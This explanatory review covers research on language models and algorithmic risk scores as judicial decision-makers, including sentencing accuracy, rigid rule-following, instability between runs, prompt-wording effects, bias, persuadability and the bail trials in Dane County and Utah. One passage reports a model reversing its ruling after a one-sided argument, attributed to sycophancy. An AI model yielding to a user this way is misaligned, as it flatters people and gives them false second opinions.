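Sentencing has no designated correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared 123 retired judges with versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: with the case alone, with examples added, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

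The study also compared accuracy, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark because nobody knows the correct one. It found that every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

One reason to measure error against the judges' average sentence, m, is that this gives the judges their lowest possible mean squared error, s², where s is the standard deviation of their sentences. But this benchmark also favors any model that stays near the average. A model that always gives the same sentence, c, without reading the case has a squared error of (c − m)², which is smaller than the judges' whenever c is within one standard deviation of m, and zero when c equals m.

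The study reasons that a model that beats the judges on this test must be closer to any plausible correct answer. That doesn't follow. If the correct sentence is t, the model has the smaller error only when

(c − t)² < s² + (m − t)²

The five judges in the earlier example gave sentences averaging 36 months, with a squared error of 288 around that average. A model that always gives 24 months has a squared error of 144 around the same average, so it passes the test. But if the correct sentence is 48 months, the judges' error is 432 and the model's is 576. The model is more accurate than the judges only if the correct sentence is below 42 months. Its error grows faster than theirs as the correct sentence rises, because 24 months is below the judges' average.

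A model that gives exactly the judges' average sentence is closer to the correct sentence than the judges are on average, whatever the correct sentence is, because it has none of their noise. But it keeps any bias they share. If judges are generally too harsh on some kind of offender, the model is too harsh as well, and a judge who sees the problem and gives a lighter sentence counts as inaccurate when measured against the average.

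A court would need to know whether a model can predict the average sentence for a case that no panel of judges has sentenced, and two cases are too few to tell. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from Haifa, used real cases and found a strong correlation between the models' sentences and those the courts had imposed. The models' sentences were also about as severe as the courts', and they agreed well between runs and between models. A model could therefore help spot sentences that are out of line with current practice. But this agreement doesn't show that current practice is right, and a model that reproduces it could also reproduce its racial gaps.

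### Following the rule or doing justice

Judges often have to weigh a rule against the circumstances of a case. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lay people and legal professionals, including judges, handle this conflict. Their six experiments used brief case descriptions and included about 50,000 decisions.

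People gave some weight to both the law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do what was just. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid. The models' decisions were also far less noisy than people's.

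Suppose one claimant files a day late because she was in hospital and another files a year late for the same reason. A judge who weighs the law against fairness might excuse the first and refuse the second. A model that behaves as Katz and Zamir describe would refuse both if instructed to apply the law, and might admit both if instructed to be fair. Whoever writes the instruction would then decide both cases in advance, perhaps without knowing anything about either claimant.

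*AI and the Law*, a summary of related research at Bar-Ilan University, describes the same rigidity outside the courtroom, in experiments on contracts where one side runs into hardship. People sometimes waived their rights or took on part of the other side's loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss in any meaningful way, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

### Error or good judgment

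Across the experiments, many language models followed the stated rule more closely than judges did, but people disagree about whether that is good. Legal formalists since Jeremy Bentham have hoped to limit the role of personal judgment. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (Surden, 2024) describes the strongest version of their project, in which a machine could apply the law without bias. A formalist would say that GPT-5 applied the law properly in the accident case and that many of the judges did not.

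Legal realists hold that judges depart from rules for moral, practical and political reasons, and that some departures help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. The damages cap used in the experiment is an example. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court struck down that very cap in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part. Similarly, the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted the real defendant in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction. The next year it ruled in another case that the law did not require specific direction, a change it could not have made if it always followed its last precedent.

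However, courts strike down rules and overturn precedents openly, and give reasons that others can criticise. The judges in the war crimes experiment ruled differently for the two defendants without mentioning the difference between them, and a defendant can't appeal against an unstated reason. The judges also disagreed about when to depart from the law. Of the 25 South Dakota judges whose designated answer was Nebraska law, 16 applied it and 9 chose Kansas law, so the plaintiff's award would have differed by $500,000 depending on the judge.

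Posner defends the judges mainly by pointing to the resemblance between models and law students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In *Judge AI*, he and Saran argue that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals because it followed precedent, the students would be better judges too. Because few people believe that about the students, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was worse.

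This argument needs more support. Experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses, running a trial or foreseeing a ruling's effects, but worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant. A similar pattern of votes in one case doesn't show that a model shares the students' other weaknesses or reasons as they do, and the students discussed policy far more often than GPT-4o or the judges. The argument also assumes that experience taught the judges when to depart from a precedent, which the experiment did not test. It is doubtful that favouring a war criminal because he later expressed regret shows professional skill.

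The comparison is evidence against treating rule-following as a complete measure of judging. Posner and Saran would limit AI judges to disputes in which rules can be applied mechanically and society accepts that they should be, with human judges able to review the results. Deciding which disputes qualify also takes judgment. In the accident case, for example, Klerman and Spamann thought South Dakota's law led to one answer, while Posner and Saran thought it left room for two. Coan and Surden (2024) likewise argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that language models can't remove the need for human judgment in constitutional law.

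Courts might also adapt their idea of justice to AI. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts that AI adjudication will encourage a shift towards "codified justice" and away from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment. If that happens, people may see judges' departures from the rules as errors simply because a cheaper, more uniform alternative exists.

### What a tidy case file leaves out

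All these experiments began after much of a court's work was done. In the accident case, an earlier judge had found the facts and set the damages. Lawyers for both sides had identified the competing laws, and the file contained every authority they cited. GPT-5 had to choose between two answers. Its perfect score is no evidence of how it would handle other problems that arise in real disputes. A judge may first have to decide which witness to believe or notice that a document is missing, and a party without a lawyer may never mention the rule that would win the case.

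The conditions also put the judges at a disadvantage. They worked without law clerks or colleagues, and their decisions affected no real people. In the war crimes case, they had 55 minutes for the whole file. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words long, which takes around 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. With more time, some of them might have given the precedent more weight or noticed that their vote contradicted their reasons, and some of the judges in the accident case might have got the parties' home state right.

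*Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, are likely to reveal much about real courts. Spamann's experiments come closer to this standard than most because they used full briefs and serving judges. Katz and Zamir used short case descriptions, which are less realistic, but they covered many more decisions and found the same rigidity in models from three companies.

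Researchers also choose cases where it is clear in advance what the law requires, so that they can count errors. Parties have less reason to take such cases to court, because their lawyers can usually predict the result and settle. The disputes that reach a judgment probably include a larger share in which the law is unclear, as it arguably was in South Dakota, and a score for following the law means much less in those cases.

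## Whether language models give stable and even-handed answers

GPT-5 gave the designated answer every time in the accident case, but the experimenters had picked a question they thought had only one answer. When the law is less clear, the same model can rule for one party and then, given the same case again, for the other. Researchers test for inconsistency by repeating a question word for word, rewording it, changing a fact that should make no difference, or giving the question to a different model.

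### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses 500 questions drawn from American federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the original rulings were probably in the models' training data. The researchers asked each of three models from 2024 every question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

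Claude 3.5 Sonnet ruled at least once for each side on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. In a smaller test, o1 did so on 14 of 50 questions, but its temperature can't be lowered.

These figures overstate how often two litigants with identical cases would get different results, because one odd answer in 20 is enough to make a question count as unstable. If q is the chance that a model gives its rarer answer on any one run, then

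chance that both answers appear in 20 runs = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰ − q²⁰

chance that two runs disagree = 2q(1 − q)

When q is 5 percent, the first figure is 64 percent and the second is just under 10. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly unanimous answers to a disproportionate number of questions.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any. In one case about commercial speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it went no further than necessary, and the answers differed from run to run on whether the restriction met this test. An arbitrator who reviews a single draft award would therefore see a competent argument and have no sign that another run might have favoured the other party.

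Newer models' answers still vary between runs. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested three models on 15 questions of the same kind from American, English and Irish courts. When the models received the facts without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer in 95 to 97 percent of runs, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave theirs in 89 to 93 percent. These are averages over all runs, so they can't be compared directly with the share of questions on which the older models gave inconsistent answers.

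A court could reduce the variation by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model favours one party in 70 percent of runs, two single runs disagree 42 percent of the time, but the majority answers from two sets of 11 runs disagree only about 14 percent of the time. If the model usually favours the wrong party, however, taking the majority makes a wrong answer more likely.

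### Asking a model what a word means

Much of the research on rewording concerns a narrower use of language models, which is finding the "ordinary meaning" of a legal text. This is what a typical English speaker would understand by the text, and courts in the United States often give it weight. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word. He defended this use of them in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

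Newsom argued that because the models were trained on text ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, they could help predict how ordinary people use words. In a second concurrence, in a case about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as "physically restraining" them, he made the more modest suggestion that models could supplement dictionaries.

The existing methods are not very rigorous either, since a judge may rely on intuition or choose between dictionaries. Some supporters therefore argue that a model only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), an early case for using models to read contracts, acknowledged that the models' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

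*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' answers change with the wording of a question. The study tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory", and worded the question in nine ways for each dispute. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Another ended with "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered.

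GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same answer to all nine versions of the prompt in only 5 of the 138 disputes. In the other 133, a lawyer for either side who tried every version could have found one that supported her client. Critics call this prompt shopping. GPT-4 was still fairly consistent, giving at least eight matching answers in about half the disputes. Three of the smaller models gave the same answer in every dispute, regardless of the facts.

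The nine versions were a harsh test. Even people find it hard to say whether they disagree that someone is not covered, and an opposing lawyer would surely object to the question. But when the researchers left out the four most troublesome versions, the answers to the other five all matched in only a third of cases.

Another objection is that Purushothama and colleagues scored the probability that a model's first word would be yes or no, rather than its full reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that this kind of scoring accounts for much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in general tests. However, Purushothama and colleagues had compared their scores with the full replies by hand and judged the scores more reliable. They also cite the law professor Jonathan Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions and found considerable sensitivity to wording however he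 processed the answers.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models seem to do better. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results that state-of-the-art commercial models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. The commercial models still sometimes gave an implausible answer when they had to say yes or no.

A model could also be consistent and still misjudge how people use a word. About 30 people had answered each of the insurance questions in an earlier survey. GPT-4's answers to the plainest version predicted the majority view in 83 percent of disputes, after the researchers used the survey to choose the best cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61 percent of them. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and she claims under a policy for damage from a sudden flow of water. Only 17 percent of respondents thought the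 policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage.

Critics also dispute Newsom's account of what a model has learned. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a chatbot asked to define a word probably draws on what dictionaries and online forums say about it, which may differ from how people use it. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) also reject chatbots as authorities on meaning in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*. One of their reasons, as Posner and Saran summarise it, is that the training data does not reflect natural, ordinary language.

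Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, would object even to an accurate model. They argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that crowdsourced meanings have no democratic authority. This objection applies to surveys as much as to chatbots, and it would not persuade a judge who believes the law should mean what the public takes it to mean. Newsom's later, more modest proposal is easier to defend, especially if the judge publishes every question and answer.

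### Facts that should make no difference

A model can give the same answer every time and still treat people differently for irrelevant reasons. Liu tested five models from 2025 by changing one detail in a short story and averaging up to ten answers to each version. In one story, a student lends her tablet to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The damage has no bearing on the student's character, yet all five models rated her more moral when the classmate broke the tablet. Other stories varied the prestige of a company, a defendant or an expert witness.

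| Detail changed | Effect on the models' answers | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate breaks the student's tablet | 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral, on a 9-point scale | 0.5 points |
| Prestigious company discriminates, compared with an ordinary one | 1.6 to 3.1 times the damages | 3 times |
| Embezzler is a doctor, compared with a receptionist | 3 months less to 13 months more in prison | 8 months more |
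| Expert comes from Ohio State, compared with Yale | Death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier, on a 10-point scale | 1.5 points |

The models favoured victims at least as much as people did, but were usually less influenced by prestige. The human figures come from other studies with different cases, so the comparison is rough. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers about the embezzler or the expert, so its results are missing from those rows.

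Ten answers are also very few when they vary this much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the largest company effect, once awarded $325 million. That award must have been against the prestigious company, because the model's ten awards against the ordinary company total only $243 million. Without it, the ratio between awards against the two companies falls from 3.1 to 1.9. Some of the remaining gap could be legitimate, since employees of a prestigious company may have lost higher pay.

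Race and gender can also affect a model's decisions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to the same scenarios with and without this information. Both models tested systematically favoured some groups over others. Adding the information shifted the answers of GPT-4.1 by an average of 3.85 logits (a logarithmic measure of odds) and those of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by 1.34. A shift of 3.85 logits would turn an evenly balanced decision into one with a 98 percent chance of going one way, but it might not change a decision the model was already nearly certain about.

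Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls that either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention race. In three of five situations, the description made no measurable difference. In English, the description made the models escalate slightly more when a caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, but it made seven of the 11 escalate less when a caller reported being followed home at night.

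A change of pronoun or gender alone can alter a model's moral judgment. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) rewrote 550 sentences with different pronouns and genders and asked models whether the conduct was fair. The most accurate model was 19.6 percent more likely to answer "fair" when the sentence described a nonbinary person, and 22.9 percent more likely to answer "unfair" when it addressed a group of men. Such results are a good reason to test any sentencing model in the same way, because tests on emergency calls and everyday moral questions can't show how large the gap would be in criminal sentences.

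### How far a better argument moves a model

The parties to a dispute present the facts to suit their case, and one of them usually has the better advocate. A judge should be open to persuasion, but the result shouldn't depend mainly on who argues best. Suttle and Lillis tested how much the advocate affects a model's decision, using four models as advocates and 20 model set-ups as judges. The advocates wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of the 15 appeals. In each trial, the judge received the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates.

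The advocates were assigned to the two sides at random, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 0.25. Across the 20 set-ups, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average.

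Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the arguments. In another test, each model first decided a case without any arguments. It then received only an argument for the side it had ruled against, either as a new question or as a reply to its first answer.

| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate wins, in the most unequal pairing | Result changes when the order is swapped | Answer changes after a one-sided argument (fresh question) | Answer changes after a one-sided argument (reply) |
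|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano appears to be the most independent judge in the first column, but probably only because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Swapping the order changed its result more often than random choice would have, and it usually accepted a one-sided argument.

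Some of the changes after a swap are ordinary variation between runs. The models' consistency when given no arguments suggests that this variation could explain all of Gemini's 11 percent but not all of Claude's 18 percent. Claude also changed its answer far more often when it could see that it had already ruled the other way. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A judge who disputes a chatbot's draft may therefore get the conclusion she wanted and mistake it for a second opinion.

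Part of the advantage came from legal content. An advocate model given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat the same model without the summary in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin. But the judge models may also have responded to qualities that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did. The judge models also consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

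The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), based on the study, reported in June that AI judges can be "very persuadable". The researchers also worry that such judges would favour parties who can afford better lawyers or better AI tools, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. But Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who also hear good and bad advocates, so their results don't show whether replacing judges with models would increase or reduce the advantage of having a good lawyer.

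### One mistake in every court

Suppose a hundred judges each decide a tenth of cases wrongly, and their errors are independent. A second judge who rehears a case that the first got wrong will usually get it right, and both will be wrong in only about 1 case in 100. If a single model replaced all the judges and got the same tenth of cases wrong in every court, it would be as accurate as they were, but rehearing a case with the same model would not correct any errors.

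If e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the errors of the first and second decision-maker, then

chance that both are wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The result is 1 percent if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 10 percent if they are identical (ρ = 1). Human judges fall in between, because they have similar training and read the same briefs. A model that varies between runs does not solve the problem, because when two runs disagree, nothing indicates which is right.

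One remedy is to use a model from another company for the second hearing, but the two models could still make related errors even if they award different amounts. In Liu's test, Claude Sonnet 4 awarded an average of $8.5 million against the ordinary company, and Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded $24.3 million on the same facts.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest that models share many of their errors. GPT-4o agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79 percent of the time, although each agreed with the real court only a little more than half the time. GPT-4o departed from the court in 46.1 percent of its answers and Claude in 47.1 percent. Because each question had only two possible answers, the share in which both departed from the court is

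(0.793 + 0.461 + 0.471 − 1) / 2 = 0.36

When GPT-4o's answer differed from the court's, Claude's did too in almost four out of five cases. If these differences had been unrelated, the share would have been about 22 percent.

This corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.58. If the same correlation held in ordinary cases and each model was wrong in a tenth of them, the second model would repeat about 62 percent of the first one's mistakes. The true figure could be quite different. The judges had disagreed about these appeals, so a model that departed from the majority wasn't necessarily wrong. Both models also relied on o1's summaries, which may have tilted some questions towards one side.

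Shared errors also harm the same people. If a model misreads a common clause in rental contracts, every tenant with that clause loses, whichever court hears the case. If the hundred judges decided those cases instead, about nine in ten of the tenants would win.

An error that a model repeats in every case is easier to correct, since one repair fixes it everywhere, but it may be harder to notice. When judges decide the same point differently, their conflicting rulings give lawyers a reason to appeal and alert higher courts to the problem. A model's repeated error produces no such conflict. The swapped formulas in the Dutch risk score OxRec went uncorrected for seven years.

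## What judges and officials do when they are shown a risk score

A risk score, accurate or not, affects a defendant only if it influences the judge's decision. It is hard to tell from court statistics how judges respond to scores, because courts usually adopt a score for everyone at once and make other reforms at about the same time. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab avoided this problem by running randomized trials in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others.

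### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court clerk numbered the cases in sequence. For even-numbered cases, staff printed the defendant's scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, and gave copies to the judge and both lawyers. The other hearings went ahead without the printout. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, point out that prosecutors couldn't steer a defendant into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next.

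*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings of three to seven minutes. In every case, the judge had information besides any risk score. He read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer might mention a job or family in the county, and the prosecutor might add information about the criminal record. If the prosecutor agreed to release on a signature, the judge usually ordered it.

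The best-known results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year. A Harvard news article on the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the judge rejected 30 percent of the recommendations. That figure appears to come from the hearings without a printout, in which he was not shown a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that he agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when he saw it, which would mean he rejected about 25 percent of the recommendations he saw.

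Random assignment also makes it possible to measure a change in errors, even though nobody knows how the people who received cash bail would otherwise have behaved. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. In each group, that share has two parts:

would behave well = released and behaved well + given cash bail unnecessarily

Researchers can observe only the first part, but if the printout raises it by one percentage point, the second part must have fallen by one point. The counts in Imai, Jiang and colleagues' first analysis illustrate this, with a new arrest as the measure of misbehaviour.

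| | Without printout (943 people) | With printout (948 people) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Released on a signature, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Given cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

Releases that ended in an arrest fell by 1.1 percentage points. Successful releases rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by the same amount. Together, these changes amount to about 1.7 fewer errors per 100 hearings, with a margin of error of roughly 7 either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated version of the data, also found no significant change.

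A trial of this size was very unlikely to detect an improvement in the judge's decisions. If the printout moved the judge only towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 decisions in 100. Even if every change had replaced an error with a correct decision, the improvement would have fallen within the margin of error. The result rules out a large effect on the court's decisions, but not a moderate benefit or harm.

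*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58 percent were released on a signature without the printout and 45 percent with it. Most of this drop was offset by more use of cash bail of $500 or less.

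These shifts had no detectable effect on defendants' outcomes. While their cases were pending, 28 percent of people in the printout group were arrested again, compared with 27 percent of the others. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Why better forecasts might not have helped

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, where people with a high score for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with a low score. Second, cash bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of the people arrested would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay. If the other 95 percent behave the same way whatever the judge decides, even a perfect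 forecast can't prevent much crime through the choice of bail.

A risk score could spare people unnecessary bail, but it estimates only what a defendant will do if released without paying. A judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would be arrested either way, those whom bail would keep from offending, and those who would offend only because of it. Someone with a 60 percent risk under either decision gets a high risk score, even though requiring cash would not lower that risk. The paper proposes a way to judge decisions by both possible outcomes, but it does not provide a score that courts could use.

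### Recommendations harsher than the judge

When the judge and the Dane County recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. The judge made the decision at every hearing, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that following the score alone could have produced. The exact result is uncertain because nobody knows how people given cash bail by the judge would have behaved if they had been released as the score recommended. Even with this uncertainty, always following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

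Whether the score would have been worse than the judge overall depends on how much each error matters. The judge's decisions were clearly better if one unnecessary demand for cash counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new arrest. At the lower weights tested, the data did not show clearly which was better.

James Greiner, who helped lead the trial, told Harvard's news service that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly. The researchers thought recalibration could fix this. They also found that the best rule was to show the judge the printout only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. That rule would have prevented about one error in 100 cases.

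Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Meta's Llama 3 the facts that go into the score and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the score, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. But Llama 3 is an old model and did not see the police account or hear the lawyers, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform with the whole file.

### One man's habits

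Judicial officers called commissioners hold these first hearings. According to Greiner and colleagues, one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of them during the trial. The Harvard article simplifies this slightly by describing a single judge, as does *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), which states that only one took part.

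The trial is therefore mainly evidence about one commissioner. More of his cases would show more precisely how he decides, but not how much judges differ. Angelova and colleagues found that a small group of judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, while a large majority made results worse, so a court can't learn from a trial of one commissioner which kind of judges it has.

Hanson's account of how he used the printout also complicates the idea of an override. He first looked at the score for missing court and the record behind it, then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He paid little attention to the violence flag, and less to the recommendation than to the scores. He suspected the recommendations came from a debate about local standards and not from evidence. He also doubted the definition of a violent crime, which by his account covered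 laws with words such as "shove" but not firing a gun into a building.

Hanson could reject a recommendation and still rely on the printout for facts. He called it the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. When Greiner asked what he would say if the tool turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." His confidence is a reason not to treat a judge's satisfaction with a tool as evidence that it works.

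In the first year of data, the printout strongly reduced variation in the type and amount of bail he set. The final report found no improvement in outcomes, so Dane County seems to have gained some consistency without any measurable gain in accuracy.

Showing the score in only half the cases may also have distorted the results. Hanson said he became better at guessing the scores he had not seen as he got used to the system. If he acted on his guesses, the score influenced both groups of cases, and the difference between them understates its effect.

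Raji and Liu suggest another way the design could hide an effect. Judges like to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees a score only half the time may largely ignore it. If she starts to follow it only once she has it in more than 60 percent of her cases, a trial that shows it in half would find no effect, even though showing it in every case would have a large one. In Raji and Liu's models, judges also follow a score less if it flags too many people as high risk or if they see it make mistakes. These are mathematical possibilities, and nobody has shown that they occurred in Dane County.

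### Judges harsher than the score in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, produced the opposite disagreement. Imai, Shin and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. The judges made the first bail decision alone, from documents, with no hearing and nobody to speak for the defendant. They read the charges and a police officer's account, looked up the criminal record if they wished, and in about half the cases also received the assessment.

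| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the recommendation without seeing it | 30% of cases | 58% of cases |
| Disagreed with the recommendation after seeing it | about 25% | 52% |
| Usual disagreement | Recommendation harsher | Judge harsher |

Seeing the recommendation had about the same effect in both places, around 6 cases in 100. The places differed in how far the judges' decisions were from the recommendations to begin with. Without the assessment, Utah judges demanded cash from about 80 percent of the people it would have recommended releasing. When they saw the recommendation to release, they still demanded cash from about 72 percent.

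Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning risk scores into recommendations, so local officials' choices partly determine whether "the algorithm" is too harsh or too lenient. Judges also affect how harsh it looks.

The Utah judges may have noticed something the score missed. In the group without the assessment, when the judge's decision and the recommendation were both release, 9.8 percent of people were arrested again within two years. The figure was 14.0 percent when the judge demanded cash but the recommendation was release, even though some of these people spent part of that time in jail. Still, 86 percent of them were not arrested again, and Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures can't show how many needed bail.

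### Two studies of the same tool in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing tool identifies people convicted of drug, fraud or larceny offences whose risk is low enough for an alternative to prison or jail, such as probation. Judges may ignore its advice, and two studies found that they often do, but the studies draw different conclusions from this.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 convictions. The AI recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. The university does not say whether these are percentage points, so if 40 in 100 drug offenders would have avoided jail anyway, the 16 percent figure could mean a rise to 46 or to 56. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average for defendants with such a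 recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac emphasise that judges followed the tool selectively. Judges often went easier on young offenders even though youth raises the risk score. This may be justified, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. Young people seem less to blame, and a risk score doesn't measure blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marriage and employment also predicted departures towards leniency, while being Black predicted departures towards longer sentences.

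Ho's results on race are similar. Judges generally gave equally harsh sentences to Black and white offenders with the same risk scores, but when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, they refused it more often for Black offenders. Black offenders received alternatives 6 percent less often than similar white offenders and served about a month longer in jail. The gap between men and women, by contrast, became smaller. If these comparisons are sound, part of the racial gap came from judges overriding the tool. Following it more closely would have removed that part, but not any bias in the arrest and conviction records used to calculate the score.

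The two studies differ most on public safety. According to Tulane University, when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7 percent if the judge chose jail. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The two percentages don't show whether jail made people more likely to reoffend. Judges may have jailed the people who seemed more dangerous for reasons missing from the score. If those people would have reoffended at a rate of 25.7 percent whatever the sentence, the figures would be the same, but sending them home would not have prevented any offences. In that case, the overrides would suggest that judges recognised real risk. Jail could also have increased reoffending, for example by making people lose their jobs.

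In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, by contrast, full compliance led to slightly more reoffending. If judges had in fact jailed the riskier people among those with the same score, the true increase would have been larger than the simulated one.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that the tool's influence declined over time, so a court that measured the effect in the first year or two would have overestimated the tool's later influence.

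### Cover for leniency in Kentucky

Kentucky gave its recommendations more force through a law that took effect in 2011. The law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding bail and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give a reason.

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky's reform found a large change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in the number of people released, and that rise faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests increased along with releases, although the score was meant to let courts release more people without more crime.

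Alex Albright, an economist, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the information in the score. Kentucky judges could already see risk levels before the law introduced a default recommendation, so the recommendation gave them little new information about a defendant. Yet judges became more lenient in cases where the system now recommended leniency. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad outcome. If a judge releases a defendant who then attacks somebody, she can point out that release was the official recommendation.

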